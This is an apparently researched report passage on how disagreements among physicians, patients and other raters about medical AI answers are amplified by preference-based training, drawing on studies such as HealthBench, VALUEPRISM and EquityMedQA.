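- Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the questions that he or she had graded. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases belonged to the guessed specialty, so they could easily have missed a real effect.
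- In 94.1% of cases there were exactly two graders. A split is then one against one, which leaves no majority to compare a dissenter with.
- Physicians had chosen the 34 criteria by consensus, which removed disagreement about what belongs on a rubric before the grading started.

The verdicts also leave out how many points each criterion is worth. In the earlier painkiller example, two physicians ticked the same boxes but scored the answer 0.27 and 0.47 because one gave the risk more weight. This dataset would count them as agreeing completely. So the 2.4% shows that physicians differ little in overall strictness when they check agreed criteria, but a developer can't use it to judge whether the choice of physicians matters.

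### When the task calls for more judgement

Physicians agree more when a question has a known answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged whether models' short answers to German exam-style questions were correct, with a reference answer on the screen. On the 200 questions that all ten rated, their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.61. The same physicians also rated how difficult those questions were, with no reference answer for difficulty, and their agreement was only 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure. Both measures put chance agreement at 0.

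Agreement is harder to reach in mental health. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four language models on eight five-point scales. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and comparing practice ratings. The intraclass correlation of their ratings, roughly the share of variation that comes from real differences between answers, still ranged from only 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually call anything under 0.40 poor.

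Some of this apparent disagreement is an artefact. If four modern models write similar answers, there is little real difference to rate, so the correlation will be low even among raters who think alike. Similar answers don't explain the gaps between the raters' averages, though. On the scale for boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer set out the limits of an AI, one psychiatrist averaged 3.8 and another 2.1. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that the more lenient one rated 4.

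In interviews, the two psychiatrists explained why their scores differed. The stricter one gave high marks only if the answer explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, because an AI can't know how isolated a user is or whom else they might consult. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both standards are reasonable, but if a developer hired only one of these psychiatrists, that choice would determine whether the model keeps saying it is an AI.

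Averaging clinicians' scores doesn't make the result neutral, because one rater can decide it. Suppose two raters give an answer a 4 with or without a reminder, while a third gives it a 2 without the reminder and a 5 with it. Adding the reminder raises the average from 3.3 to 4.3, so training will teach the model to add one every time, even though only the third rater prefers it.

Jafari and colleagues chose their three psychiatrists to differ in specialty and outlook, so the study shows that such gaps can exist, not how common they are. The paper is also inconsistent about its scoring. It describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but elsewhere it treats high scores on the two harm scales as meaning more harm. The psychiatrist who was strictest about boundaries gave the highest scores on both, so it is unclear whether that psychiatrist found the answers more harmful than the other two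 did, or less. This weakens the claim that each psychiatrist's ratings follow from one coherent philosophy, though the evidence on boundaries does not depend on that claim.

The psychiatrists disagreed most on answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where the stakes are highest, and least on answers about ADHD. The difference was small, about 0.14 of a point in average deviation.

### Fifty dilemmas, 25 physicians and 12 models

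Chandak and colleagues created VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 dilemmas and a method for analysing the choices, to measure disagreement about values directly. In one dilemma, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. She may survive, perhaps with severe disability, and her parents want everything done. The physician must recommend either continuing intensive care or taking her off the ventilator and keeping her comfortable. Hospital policy and the law allow both.

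The kappa of 0.244 reported earlier is for the 25 US-based physicians who answered all 50 dilemmas. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Some pairs of physicians agreed on 82% of the dilemmas and others on only 38%. Physician reviewers had rejected 60 of the 110 candidate dilemmas, often because the decision depended on evidence rather than values, so the remaining 50 don't represent everyday medicine.

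When the 12 models were asked about each dilemma repeatedly, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas. How much a model's recommendations varied on a dilemma had little or no relationship on average to how much physicians disagreed about it, with a mean correlation of −0.005 across the models.

When Chandak and colleagues removed the prompt's instruction to choose, about 99% of the answers still recommended one option, so the instruction doesn't explain why the models chose. The choices also depended little on wording. In a separate test of three models, rewording the sentences about values changed fewer than 9% of the choices, compared with 3% when the researchers reran the same text. Reversing the meaning of those sentences, for example by having the patient want the other treatment, changed 23%.

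The physicians' spread is variation among 25 people, while each model's is variation across ten runs of one program. A single physician asked ten times might be just as consistent. But a model advises more patients than a single physician does, and nearly all of them will hear the same advice about the ventilator, while the patients of 25 physicians will hear a range.

#### How choices reveal priorities

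For each dilemma, reviewers tagged what each option does to the four values of autonomy, benefit, avoiding harm and justice: +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's tags from the first's gives a difference, Δ, for each value. A statistical model then looks for the four weights, w, that best predict someone's choices across all 50 dilemmas:

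ln(chance of choosing the first option / chance of choosing the second) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

A doctor could either hold a psychiatric patient against her will or discharge her. In VALUEPRISM, holding her promotes benefit and avoiding harm but violates autonomy and justice. If discharge promotes autonomy and doesn't affect the other three values, the differences between holding and discharging her are −2 for autonomy, +1 for benefit, +1 for avoiding harm and −1 for justice. For a physician whose respective weights are 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted sum is −1.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.6, which corresponds to a 35% chance of holding the patient.

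Chandak and colleagues convert the weights to percentages by dividing each by 0.262, taking the exponential and scaling the four results to add up to 100%. They chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. This physician's percentages are 45% for autonomy, 31% for benefit, 14% for avoiding harm and 10% for justice, close to the pooled panel's 44, 29, 15 and 13. The conversion widens the gaps between the weights. For this physician, autonomy weighs three times as much as justice, but its percentage is more than four times as large. A model's 6% for autonomy therefore doesn't mean it sided with the patient's wishes in 6% of cases.

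#### Are the models within the physicians' range?

Chandak and colleagues measured how far each physician's profile lay from that of the rest of the panel, and counted a model as an outlier if it lay further from the pooled profile than 95% of physicians did. By this test, the study's main one, eight of the 12 models were outliers. The models also differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, so they don't all share the same priorities.

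Chance widens the physicians' range, though, which makes it easier for a model to fall inside it. Each physician's profile rests on 50 single choices, so some physicians will land far from the centre by chance alone. When the researchers used a method that allows for this, the same four outliers remained and four more models probably fell outside the range (88% to 94% probability). For another two, the probabilities were 71% and 62%. Only Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral's model were more likely to be inside the range than outside it.

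Models can also differ from physicians in a consistent direction that a measure of overall distance doesn't show. All 12 models gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did, and the published profiles show that six gave it less than any of the 25 physicians. The lowest weight any physician gave it was 16.7%, while GPT 5.2 gave it 6.1%. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave autonomy 12.0%. That brought its overall profile just inside the physicians' range, but it still gave autonomy less weight than every physician did. Its majority recommendation differed from its predecessor's in six of the 50 dilemmas. OpenAI partly funded the study. A panel of mostly academic American physicians may value autonomy unusually highly, so the gap shows only that the models differ from this panel in the same direction, not that they are wrong.

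### From a 60–40 split to 98%

Training has to turn disagreement into a signal, and the rule for doing so is called aggregation. Suppose that 60% of clinicians prefer answer A to a certain question and 40% prefer B. The simplest rule is to ask three of them and take the majority. If the three are picked at random and judge independently, A wins when all three prefer it or exactly two do:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

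So the label is A about 65% of the time. With 25 clinicians instead of three, it would be A about 85% of the time. A bigger panel makes the label more predictable, but the label still records only which option won, so a two-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one.

In Philipp and colleagues' German test set, a single physician's vote settled 2,537 of the 18,000 labels (14%) outside the 200 shared questions. Two physicians rated each of these 18,000 answers. On 2,770 they produced no majority, because they disagreed or someone abstained, so a tenth physician rated those answers too. The dataset keeps the individual ratings, so anyone can identify these answers, but training a model only on the final labels would make no distinction between a label settled by the tenth physician and a unanimous one. Physicians also abstained more often on harder questions (the median physician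 abstained 13.7% of the time on the hardest and 2.7% on the easiest), so the labels on hard questions come disproportionately from the more confident physicians.

A developer can train the reward model on every individual label instead of the majority vote, which preserves the split between clinicians at that stage. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% chance of preferring answer A corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, between the two answers.

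The loss comes in the next step, when the language model trains against those scores. The penalty for moving too far from the starting model, known as the KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler), grows as the model's probabilities for different answers change. A number called β sets its size, and the model is trained to maximise:

average reward − β × (KL distance from the starting model)

The best possible solution has a simple form:

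odds of A after training = odds of A before training × exp(score gap / β)

If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the odds become exp(10 × ln 1.5) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives A about 98% of the time. With a β of 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the model gives A 60% of the time, as often as the clinicians would. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result and put the β values developers typically use between 0.01 and 0.1. Their proof also covers Direct Preference Optimization, which skips the separate reward model.

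The table shows how often the trained model gives answer A, starting from even odds.

| Clinicians who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With no penalty, the model would always choose the majority's answer, however narrow the majority. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the example of a 51–49 split. Majority voting adds to the effect. If the reward model learns from three-person majorities instead of individual labels, the split in its training data becomes 65–35, and with β at 0.1 the trained model gives B about once in 450 answers instead of once in 59.

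These figures assume that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model has learned the split exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, developers often stop earlier, and what a reward model learned from thousands of other questions affects its scores on this one. The result also depends on the original model. If it gave A only 10% of the time, the same training with β at 0.1 would raise that to about 87%, not 98%. The calculation shows the direction and strength of training's effect, but a real model could differ noticeably from these figures.

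It does fit the behavior of the VALUEPRISM models, which repeatedly gave the same recommendation where physicians were divided. But those models had already completed their training, and another part of it might have made them just as consistent.

Slocum and colleagues point out that this sharpening towards the majority view helps when disagreement is just error. If 80% of physicians say that a dose is dangerous and the other 20% misread the decimal point, the model shouldn't approve the dose one time in five. But the formula treats a misread decimal point the same way as a considered view about ventilating a premature baby, and the HealthBench data can't show which kind of disagreement is more common.

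Copying the split would not be much better, because a patient whose doctors would divide 60–40 gains little from a model that picks between their views at random. An answer could instead recommend A and include the fact that many clinicians would advise B. The VALUEPRISM models did part of this, since their explanations usually mentioned values on both sides before settling on one. A patient would learn from this that the choice involves a trade-off, but not that four in ten clinicians would have chosen differently. Some training methods also preserve more of the disagreement.

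Sharpening also magnifies differences between panels. Suppose one panel prefers A by 52 to 48 and another prefers B by the same margin. Few people would notice the difference by reading the labels. But if β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the first panel's model would give A 69% of the time after training and the second panel's 31%. If the panels were split 60–40 in opposite directions, the figures would be 98% and 2%. The choice of panel should therefore matter most where clinicians are closely divided, and hardly at all where nearly everyone agrees.

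## Does a different panel produce a different model?

Two panels can train a model to favor opposite answers even when they agree on what a good answer should contain. Suppose a woman writes that one of her calves has been swollen since a long flight. Answer A advises emergency care because the cause could be a blood clot. Answer B asks about breathlessness, earlier clots and medication before giving any advice. Panels P and Q both want an answer to recommend emergency care and ask these questions, but they divide the points between the two differently.

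| | Panel P | Panel Q |
|---|---|---|
| Points for sending her to emergency care | 8 | 3 |
| Points for asking for the missing details | 4 | 7 |
| Score of answer A | 8/12 = 0.67 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| Score of answer B | 4/12 = 0.33 | 7/10 = 0.70 |

If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the formula in the previous section predicts that a model trained on P's rubric will send her to emergency care 97% of the time, and that one trained on Q's rubric will do so 2% of the time.

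Some training methods ignore the size of the gap. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes the scores of several answers to the same question, subtracts their average from each and divides by their standard deviation. With only two answers, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1. In this step, a panel that gave the two criteria 6 and 5 points would therefore push the model towards emergency care as hard as P does.

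An answer that told the woman to go to hospital and asked its questions in the same message would score 1.0 with both panels, so their disagreement doesn't affect a model that learns to write such answers. The weights matter when an answer can't do both, perhaps because the developer penalises length or because a list of questions would make the urgent advice easy to miss.

Three medical experiments come close to testing how much the choice of judge matters in practice, though none involved a language model. Two used programs that sort patient records or images into categories, and the third used one that estimates a patient's pain from an X-ray. A program that must give a single category or number can't satisfy two judges who want different answers, so disagreement between judges is likely to show up more starkly in these programs than in a chatbot.

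### Eleven consultants and the same 60 records

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) uses labels from 11 intensive-care consultants at one Glasgow hospital. Each consultant independently graded the same 60 patient records from A (fairly stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each record consisted of heart rate, blood pressure, two oxygen measurements and the doses of two drugs that support the circulation.

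The researchers trained a separate classifier on each consultant's labels and kept everything else the same. They ran all 11 classifiers on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half the records came from patients who left intensive care alive within the hour, and half from patients who died within the hour. The average kappa between two classifiers was 0.255, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Agreement was a little lower on the patients about to leave (0.21) than on those about to die (0.28).

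A classifier can pick up its labeller's habits, as the results for two of the consultants show. Consultant 2 put six of the Glasgow records (10%) in category E, and the classifier trained on those labels put 11.2% of the Bern records there. Consultant 8 put one Glasgow record (1.7%) in category E, and the classifier trained on that consultant's labels put 1.5% of the Bern records there. The consultants' totals differed by five records in Glasgow, while their classifiers' totals differed by about 250 in Bern. Both classifiers reproduced their own consultant's labels well, so each consultant was probably applying a fairly consistent rule.

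For the other consultants, it is harder to tell whether their labels reflect a consistent outlook or slips. Sixty records is very few to learn from, and even two classifiers trained on different samples of one person's labels would disagree to some extent. Sylolypavan and colleagues leave it to future work to have consultants grade some records twice.

How much the consultants' classifiers disagree also depends on how finely their outputs are grouped. In a second test, the researchers averaged each classifier's grades over the last five hours, on a scale where E is 5. They counted an average of 4 or more as a prediction of death and an average of up to 3 as a prediction of discharge. Agreement rose to 0.59 for the patients who died but was only 0.28 for those who left alive.

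These comparisons are between individuals, but a developer would normally combine several people's labels, as Sylolypavan and colleagues also did. A classifier trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.25 out of 1 on the Bern records, while one trained on the majority vote of only the consultants whose labels were easiest to learn scored 0.44. In the second test, the latter's advantage was only slight under the broader reading of the grades. Changing who voted could therefore produce a noticeably different classifier, even with the same patients and the same voting rule.

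Selecting people in this way may exclude good judges. A consultant whose labels are hard to learn may be inconsistent, or may follow a sensible rule too complicated to recover from 60 records. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) raises a related problem with language models, arguing that existing training methods treat differences between annotators as differences in preference and ignore differences in their competence to judge. It proposes estimating the two separately from cases in which clinicians override a system's recommendation. Until someone can do that reliably, a developer who replaces a panel won't know whether the new model reflects different values or just more careful work.

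### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

The second experiment replaced doctors' judgements with patients' reports. Doctors usually grade osteoarthritis of the knee from an X-ray. Among patients with the same grade, those from poorer and minority groups report more pain, and some researchers had suspected that the extra pain came from stress or other causes outside the knee.

*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) used 36,369 observations of 4,172 people's knees. Black patients were in severe pain 58% of the time, compared with 38% for patients overall, and the median Black patient had worse pain than three quarters of the others. The researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from the X-ray alone.

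Pierson and colleagues report that the network's severity scores explained much more of the racial gap in pain than the standard grades did. If stress alone made one of two knees with the same grade hurt far more, the X-rays should not reveal which knee hurts more. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes the result as evidence that the standard grades may overlook features of injured knees that cause pain, which would disadvantage minority and low-income patients.

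The experiment changed both who supplied the labels and what the labels measured, because radiologists graded damage and patients scored their own pain. It therefore can't show that patients and radiologists would disagree if both graded damage or both graded pain. It does show what can happen when a model is trained on a profession's standard measure. A network trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades would have learned to leave out whatever the grades omit, and high agreement among radiologists would have made the omission harder to notice.

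### Ten experts and one skin-cancer program

The third experiment is the closest to the painkiller and swollen-calf examples, in which the judges agreed on the facts but differed over what mattered more. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) began with a program trained on 10,015 images to distinguish seven kinds of skin lesion. Three dermatologists then agreed on a table of rewards and penalties for every combination of true and predicted diagnosis, with a heavier penalty for missing a melanoma than for missing a less dangerous cancer. After further training on that table, the program recognised about 136 of the 171 melanomas in the test set, up from 105, and its average accuracy stayed about the same.

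The dermatologists' priorities also influenced doctors who had no part in writing the table. In a test, 89 dermatologists recognised 62.4% of melanomas unaided, 69.4% with the original program's help and 83.9% with the retrained program's.

This comparison shows that adding a panel's preferences changes a program, but not that two panels would produce different programs. Barata and colleagues also report that changing the table brought "only minor changes or degradation of results". That counts against a large panel effect, although they don't describe how they changed the table, and a table written by other dermatologists might have differed more.

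The researchers did, however, ask more experts for their preferences, and ten gave complete answers. In the simplest version, the original program estimates the probability that a lesion is malignant, and each expert states how high that probability must be before the lesion should be cut out. The program is not retrained, so only the expert's cut-off varies. With these cut-offs, the program selected an average of 85.4% of melanomas for removal (95% confidence interval 74.7% to 96.0%). For an average over ten experts, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points between experts. When the researchers used the experts' reward tables instead, the average was 82.5%, and the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 9.5 points.

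Without any expert preferences, the program would have removed 68.4% of melanomas. As a group, the experts therefore led it to miss fewer cancers, but the size of the effect varied considerably from one expert to another.

Barata and colleagues simulated the monitoring of 524 high-risk patients who had a total of 7,375 lesions, 55 of which were early melanomas.

| Decision rule | Melanomas removed, of 55 | Patients losing more than three harmless lesions |
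|---|---|---|
| Program's most likely diagnosis | 5 | 2 |
| Median of the ten experts' cut-offs | 14 | 13 |
| Lowest of the ten experts' cut-offs | 27 | 98 |
| Program trained on the median rewards | 34 | 23 |

The second and third rows use the same program and the same ten experts. When the program follows the most cautious answers instead of the median, it catches 13 more melanomas, but 85 more patients have at least four harmless lesions removed. Nobody can tell from an image whether that trade-off is worthwhile, and with a panel of cautious experts, it would have been made without anyone noticing that there was a choice.

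The last row complicates this, because the program trained on rewards found more melanomas than the most cautious cut-offs did and removed far fewer harmless lesions. This was partly because it could send doubtful lesions for monitoring, as it did with 3,045 harmless ones. A better method can therefore reduce a conflict between judges, much as an answer that gives urgent advice and asks questions satisfies both P and Q.

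### Language models trained on different people's ratings

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study in which one language model was trained separately on the preferences of different groups of clinicians. The closest experiment, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), recruited 1,095 members of the public in the United States and Germany through an online research platform. Each person rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender, on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

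The researchers used Direct Preference Optimization to train copies of seven small language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each copy on one group's ratings. They used the same number of ratings for each group in a comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as a yes or no.

- Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's.
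- Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', or about five more answers in every 100.
- Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants'.

Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training. Using women's ratings rather than men's made about a seventh as much difference as training itself. The differences also appeared only in the quality that people had rated. Training on women's toxicity ratings had no detectable effect on emotional awareness.

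The rule for combining ratings mattered more than the choice of group. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when the researchers kept every individual rating, by 0.158 when they used a majority vote, and by 0.039 when they kept only the answers on which all raters agreed. Some of this difference could come from the amount of data, since about three people rated each answer and a majority vote reduces their ratings to one label. But averaging also leaves one label per answer, and with it toxicity fell by 0.229. Much of the useful information was apparently in how far raters disagreed, which a majority vote discards.

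The agreement among the seven models is weaker evidence for the group results than it might seem, because all seven learned from the same ratings. Participants rated answers drawn at random from a pool of 1,761. The 138 Black participants can have supplied at most 690 ratings for each quality, enough to cover 39% of the pool, so the groups rated partly different answers. A chance difference between those sets of answers would show up in all seven models. To rule that out, the researchers would have to recruit new people from each group and train the models again.

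The scores also don't show which group gave better feedback. Black and conservative participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants did, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower. Perhaps a model changes less when its raters already find most answers sensitive enough. GPT-4o-mini also scores by its own standard, so a low score means that a model moved less towards that standard. Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 answers and found that it matched them in 85% of cases.

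### From these experiments to medical language models

The intensive-care and skin-cancer results mostly compare individuals, whose differences shrink when a panel pools its judgements. If the share of melanomas removed varies between experts with a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap between two randomly chosen experts has a standard deviation of about 21 points. The gap between the averages of two panels of 25, recruited in the same way from the same profession, has a standard deviation of about 4 points. A company that replaced its 260 physicians with another 260 recruited in the same way would probably get much the same model. This fits the finding that individual physicians account for only 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench verdicts.

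Pooling does not remove differences between the populations from which panels are drawn, and clinicians in different countries do want different things from a model. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) reports a survey on whether models should adapt their answers to the user's language or give consistent answers in every language. Among medical professionals, 57% in the United States favoured adapting, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. If these were preferences between two answers, then under the formula with β at 0.1, a model trained on the American split would adapt 94% of the time and one trained on the German split about 0.2% of the time. The survey involved no training, so these figures only indicate how much training could amplify a moderate difference of opinion.

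The same survey suggests that developers can't replace missing clinicians with simulated ones. Language models told to answer as medical professionals chose consistency 83.6% of the time, while real professionals chose it 53.7% of the time. Giving the models a nationality did not reproduce the differences between countries.

Training on rubrics from ClinAlign's physicians raised scores on HealthBench, whose criteria came from other physicians, which is also evidence that panels have a lot in common. GPT-5.1 drafted the ClinAlign rubrics, and its drafts added more to the scores than the physicians' edits did, so changing only the clinicians who check such drafts may make little difference.

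There is good evidence that a program can take on the habits of whoever labels its training data, and some evidence that language models take on measurable tendencies from different groups of raters. It is reasonable to infer that two panels of clinicians would produce medical language models that give noticeably different advice, but nobody appears to have tested this, and the size of the effect is unknown. The inference is strongest for questions on which clinicians are closely divided and for panels from different populations.

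Lyu and colleagues have much of the data a test would need, with three independent physician labels on each of 7,034 pairs of answers. If their records link labels to specialties, they could train one copy of a model on the surgeons' labels and another on the internists', using the same questions. For comparison, they would also need two copies trained on labels from random halves of the whole panel. If those two copies differed as much as the surgeons' and internists' copies did, specialty would have made no detectable difference.

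Such a test would also need judges, and who they are can affect the result. When the eight physicians re-tagged the 50 dilemmas for Chandak and colleagues, the top priority of half the models changed. The physicians agreed with one another on 59% of the tags and with the original tags on 70%. Most of the disagreements were about whether an option affected a value at all, and few were about the direction of the effect. Surgeons and internists would both have to grade both models, because either group might prefer the model its own colleagues had trained.

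## Do patients and other health workers judge answers as physicians do?

Most people who ask a language model about their health aren't physicians, and they may notice different faults in an answer or accept different risks. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, had physicians, health equity experts and members of the public look for bias in answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model from 2023. They also released EquityMedQA, seven sets of questions (4,619 in all) designed to draw out biased answers.

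### Three groups and the same answers

The 11 physicians practised family, general, internal or emergency medicine and had 6 to 20 years' experience after residency. The nine equity experts came from fields such as social work, epidemiology, public health and podiatry, and five of them also had medical training. The study had no separate group of nurses or community health workers, so the equity experts are the closest it came to other health workers. A survey company recruited 262 American consumers to match the US population in age and ethnicity. None had professional training in medicine or health equity.

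All three groups rated answers to the same 240 questions. Of these, 140 were ordinary health questions and 100 came from a set that deliberately included offensive remarks and false premises, so the results overstate how often everyday answers would seem biased. Raters marked each answer as having no bias, minor bias or significant bias, then ticked the kind of bias, such as a stereotype or a failure to correct a prejudiced question. Each consumer saw three answers drawn at random. No consumer saw answers to two of the questions, so the comparison covers the other 238.

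| | Physicians | Equity experts | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that reported any bias | 7.8% | 22% | 43% |
| Ratings that reported significant bias | 2.5% | 6.4% | 19.6% |
| Answers biased by majority vote, of 238 | 4 | 19 | 50 |
| Agreement within the group (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Consumers reported bias more than five times as often as physicians. But within each of the three groups, people hardly agreed on which answers were biased, and alpha was close to 0, the level expected by chance. Two physicians gave the same verdict about 87% of the time, largely because they rarely reported bias. Two people who each flagged 7.8% of answers at random would match 86% of the time.

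Pfohl and colleagues also report Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance alone produces 50% agreement on a yes-or-no question. The kappa is 0.74 for physicians, 0.40 for equity experts and 0.52 for consumers. The consumers' figure doesn't fit the rest of the data, because it would mean that two consumers agreed 76% of the time, which would put alpha near 0.5 at their rate of reporting bias. Raw agreement of 52% would fit an alpha of 0.02, so the published figure may be that percentage rather than a kappa.

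The groups therefore differed mostly in how readily they called an answer biased. Consumers called 50 answers biased, including 46 that physicians did not, but another set of consumers might well have picked different ones, so the 46 can't be treated as biased answers that physicians overlooked.

The researchers measured agreement only within groups, but the majority votes limit how high agreement between groups could be. Even if the consumers' 50 answers included all four of the physicians', the two groups would differ on 46, so kappa between them could be at most 0.12. The same calculation gives a maximum of 0.33 for physicians and equity experts, and 0.49 for equity experts and consumers.

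How much physicians and equity experts differed depended on the questions. Across EquityMedQA, physicians reported bias in 14.1% of answers and equity experts in 12.6%. But when they compared Med-PaLM 2 with its predecessor on ordinary health questions, equity experts considered one answer less biased in 21% of pairs and physicians in only 4%. Both groups favoured the newer model when they had a preference. Because physicians nearly always called a tie, a developer who trained on such comparisons would get about five times as many usable labels from the equity experts.

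Consumers also differed a great deal among themselves. People aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, while people aged 65 or over reported it in 22%, about the same rate as the equity experts. Black participants reported bias in 59% of ratings and White participants in 37%, and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age and gender. The people who use most health care tend to be older, so a sample that matches the general population doesn't match them. If Google had recruited only people aged 65 or over, the consumers' ratings would have been much closer to the professionals' ratings.

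Pfohl and colleagues suggest that consumers may have reported so much more bias because they brought a wider range of experience and because they were cautious when a question called for expertise they lacked. Effort may also have played a part. The consumers took a median of 13 minutes over their three answers, while the physicians took a median of about one minute per item, and one physician rated 3,006 items.

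Most of the professional raters missed a biased answer in a separate test on nine questions about racial myths in medicine. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the misconception that Black and White people's skin differs in thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts marked the answer as biased.

### How many bleeds would you accept to prevent a stroke?

The Google study asked only about bias. Clinical researchers have long asked patients and physicians about acceptable risk, often using atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, prevents many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding and requires regular blood tests. (Many patients now take newer drugs that don't require them.)

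Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues (2001), in *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, interviewed 63 physicians who treated atrial fibrillation and 61 patients at high risk of developing it in Nova Scotia, Canada. They looked for the point at which each person would no longer accept warfarin. On average, patients would tolerate 17.4 extra bleeds per 100 people over two years on the drug, while physicians would tolerate 10.3. Patients considered warfarin worthwhile if it prevented 1.8 strokes per 100 people, while physicians wanted 2.5.

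These are averages, and the two groups' answers overlapped, with standard deviations of 7.1 bleeds for patients and 6.1 for physicians. If both sets of answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen physician would accept more bleeding than a randomly chosen patient about 22% of the time.

Some of the same researchers later questioned this result in *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Alonso-Coello, Montori and colleagues, 2008). They point out that the interviews hadn't stressed how inconvenient warfarin is, or that a bleed or a stroke can be fatal. Physicians already knew this and may have taken it into account. If patients didn't know it, part of the gap came from a difference in information rather than in values.

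The researchers therefore planned a study that gave both groups the same, fuller descriptions. *Values and preferences for oral antithrombotic therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Alonso-Coello and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 96 outpatients and 96 physicians, who were asked how many extra bleeds per 100 people they would accept over two years if warfarin prevented three more strokes than aspirin. The median was 10 in both groups.

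The physicians' figure had hardly changed since 2001, while the patients' was much lower, as one would expect if the Canadian patients had lacked information. But the new interviews took place in Spain and the published figures are medians instead of means, so the comparison can't establish whether they had. Patients' limits still varied more widely, from 0 to 100 extra bleeds, compared with 0 to 50 for physicians. One cluster of patients would have accepted more than 35, and the physicians had no such cluster.

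A Japanese survey found that patients and physicians weighed the risks of stroke and bleeding differently. *Japanese Patients’ and Physicians’ Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* presented 152 patients and 164 physicians with choices between treatments with different risks. To the patients, a disabling stroke mattered 2.6 times as much as a major bleed outside the skull and 16 times as much as a less serious bleed.

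Patients don't always move towards the experts' view as they learn more. I.M. Matters' *Decisional conflict* (2012) describes a study from Ottawa in which patients who received detailed figures were more likely to choose either warfarin or no treatment, and less likely to choose aspirin, the middle option.

This difference affects what a model could learn from each group. If warfarin caused 15 extra bleeds per 100 people, and the number of extra bleeds people would accept followed a bell curve around the 2001 averages, about 63% of patients but only 22% of physicians would accept the drug. For a model that starts out equally likely to recommend warfarin or not, the earlier formula with β at 0.1 predicts that training on the patients' preferences would lead it to recommend warfarin more than 99% of the time. After training on the physicians' preferences, it would practically never recommend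 it.

The first model, trained on the patients' panel, would give unwelcome advice to 37% of patients, and the second to 63%. If the 2015 medians are right, the two panels would train similar models on this question, and either model would give unwelcome advice to a large share of patients.

### The case against patients as raters

Patients usually can't tell from reading an answer whether the dose in it is right. Some evidence for this objection comes from *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012), which argues that patients' preferences should count for more. It cites an American study of patients with stable coronary disease who were having a narrowed artery opened. Nearly 90% believed the procedure would lower their risk of a heart attack, despite definitive evidence that it doesn't. Such patients might well prefer an answer that repeated the mistake, and a model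 trained on their labels would then learn it.

Patients may also favour an answer because it is pleasant to read. The woman with the swollen calf may be grateful to hear that she has probably strained a muscle, and she won't know to mark that answer down until the clot reaches her lungs. A long answer can look thorough to someone who doesn't know which parts matter.

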